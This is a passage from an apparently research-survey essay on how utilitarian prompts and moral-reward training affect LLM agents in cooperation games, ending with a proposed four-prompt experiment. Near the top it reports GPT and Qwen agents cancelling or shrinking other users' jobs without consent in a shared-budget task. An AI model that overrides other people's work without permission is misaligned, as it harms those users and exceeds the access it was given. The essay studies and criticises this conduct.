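| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |

In the budget task, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were more forceful. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

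Cancelling another user's trivial job to save an important one is a mild form of instrumental harm that seems to raise the total, and agents did it without any utilitarian instruction. An act utilitarian might approve, but would also have to count the users who stop sharing a budget once they learn that other people's agents cancel their work. The scores leave out this loss of users.

Paliskara and colleagues improved the Claude teams by adding a leader told to create the most value by the end of the run. Every version of this leader helped at every team size. With a further instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outscored the single agent. In the software task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they all knew the order of priority. The leader experiment is perhaps the closest of these results to a test of a utilitarian instruction, because it asks an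 agent to maximize a total across people. But the leader also had authority that ordinary members lacked. The improvement from a shared order of priority also suggests that a common aim is less useful when agents can't tell whose needs come first.

### Agents trained on explicit preferences

A training reward can specify an agent's goal more precisely than a persona prompt does. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and the deontological one penalized defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple games.

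With the payoffs in the introduction, the utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating with a defector than for defecting in return, while the deontological reward doesn't penalize defecting in return. Backmann and colleagues mention earlier findings that moral training can make models easier for selfish players to exploit. For a utilitarian, the more serious risk is that the model learns to cooperate unconditionally, because a reward based on total payoffs can teach it that refusing to cooperate at the right time is useful only if some of its training partners respond to refusals.

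Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 400 worked examples for each of two other preferences. One agent maximized its own expected payoff. The other, which they call moral, maximized

½ × (own expected payoff) + ½ × (own payoff if the partner used the same strategy)

The second half of the formula is the universalizing rule described earlier, and the formula doesn't include the partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with totals of 90, 100 and 30, the trained agent cooperated after its partner cooperated only 32 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the other five sets of payoffs. The formula explains the difference. If both players cooperate, each gets 45. If the second mover always defects after the first cooperates, one player gets 90 and the other 10, so an agent equally likely to be in either position expects 50.

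After a defection, this agent cooperated only 6 percent of the time on average, although cooperating would have added at least 40 points to the total. If everyone copied an agent that opens by cooperating, nobody would face an opening defection, so the second half of the formula gives no guidance on how to respond to one. That leaves the first half, which favours defecting. A Kantian agent that works as designed can therefore look selfish where a utilitarian would make a sacrifice, so its results can't stand in for a utilitarian's.

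Training didn't remove every inconsistency. The self-interested agent always cooperated as first mover in this game, even though this was a mistake given its stated beliefs about the partner. Lu and colleagues think the choice of training examples may be the reason.

### An experiment with four prompts

A direct test would give the same model four prompts: act-utilitarian, rule-utilitarian, altruistic (put others first), and neutral, with no moral theory. It would use the wording controls described earlier and test each prompt under the same changes in payoffs, group size and how responsive the other players are.

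An extended version of the earlier ten-round game can include all of these changes. The agent's gift of 1 unit now produces either 3 units or half a unit for the others, and there can be several other players. If the agent refuses to give in the first round, each of them may start giving for the remaining nine, with probability q, and each of their gifts still adds a net 2 units to the total. The agent learns about q from a record of 20 earlier cases. With k other players and gifts worth 3 units, the expected totals are

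giving in all ten rounds: 20

refusing once, then giving: 18 + 18kq

Refusing once is better when q is above 1/(9k), which is about 0.11 with one other player and 0.03 with four. The best choice therefore depends on both the record and the size of the group:

| Earlier players who reformed after a refusal | Best choice with one other player | Best choice with four other players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Always give | Always give |
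| 1 of 20 | Always give (20 against 18.9) | Refuse once (21.6 against 20) |
| 8 of 20 | Refuse once (25.2 against 20) | Refuse once (46.8 against 20) |

The agent should never give when its gift is worth only half a unit to the others. The four prompts, two gift values, three records and two group sizes make 48 conditions.

The game also needs a harmful option, such as giving up 1 unit to destroy 3 of another player's. The rules should state that using this option never changes what anyone does later. It lowers the total by 4, so no utilitarian should use it. An agent that uses it more often with the utilitarian prompt than without it is over-enacting the role.

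Act and rule utilitarianism would often recommend the same choices in this game. The experimenter could separate them by adding a version in which the players have publicly agreed to give nothing to anyone who has never given. In the last round, a gift to such a player still adds 2 to the total and can't affect anything later, so an act utilitarian should give. A rule utilitarian may refuse, because the agreement deters free-riding only if people expect one another to keep it.

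The accounts of utilitarian prompts from the introduction predict different results:

| Account | Gifts worth 3 units | Gifts worth half a unit | Response to the record and group size | Useless harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful utilitarian | Gives, except for a useful refusal | Keeps | Follows the table above | Never |
| Caricature | Keeps | Keeps | Little or none | More than with the neutral prompt |
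| Safety training overrides the role | Gives as it does with the neutral prompt | The same | The same as with the neutral prompt | Never |
| Following cues in the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Little, unless the prompt mentions incentives | Depends on the wording |

An agent prompted to be altruistic may give even when the gift is worth only half a unit. If an agent prompted to be utilitarian did the same, it would be treating utilitarianism as generosity.

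Before interpreting these results, the experimenter has to check that the agent understands the game. The experimenter should ask separate copies of the model, whose answers don't enter the game, what each player receives after a gift, how many earlier players reformed, and which of two plans has the higher expected total. If the copies get these wrong, the agent may be bad at arithmetic rather than indifferent to others. If they answer correctly and the agent still doesn't adjust its play, like several of the models in Huynh and colleagues' game, the experimenter can rerun the game with the expected totals in the prompt. If the agent still doesn't adjust, the utilitarian goal in its prompt isn't guiding its play.
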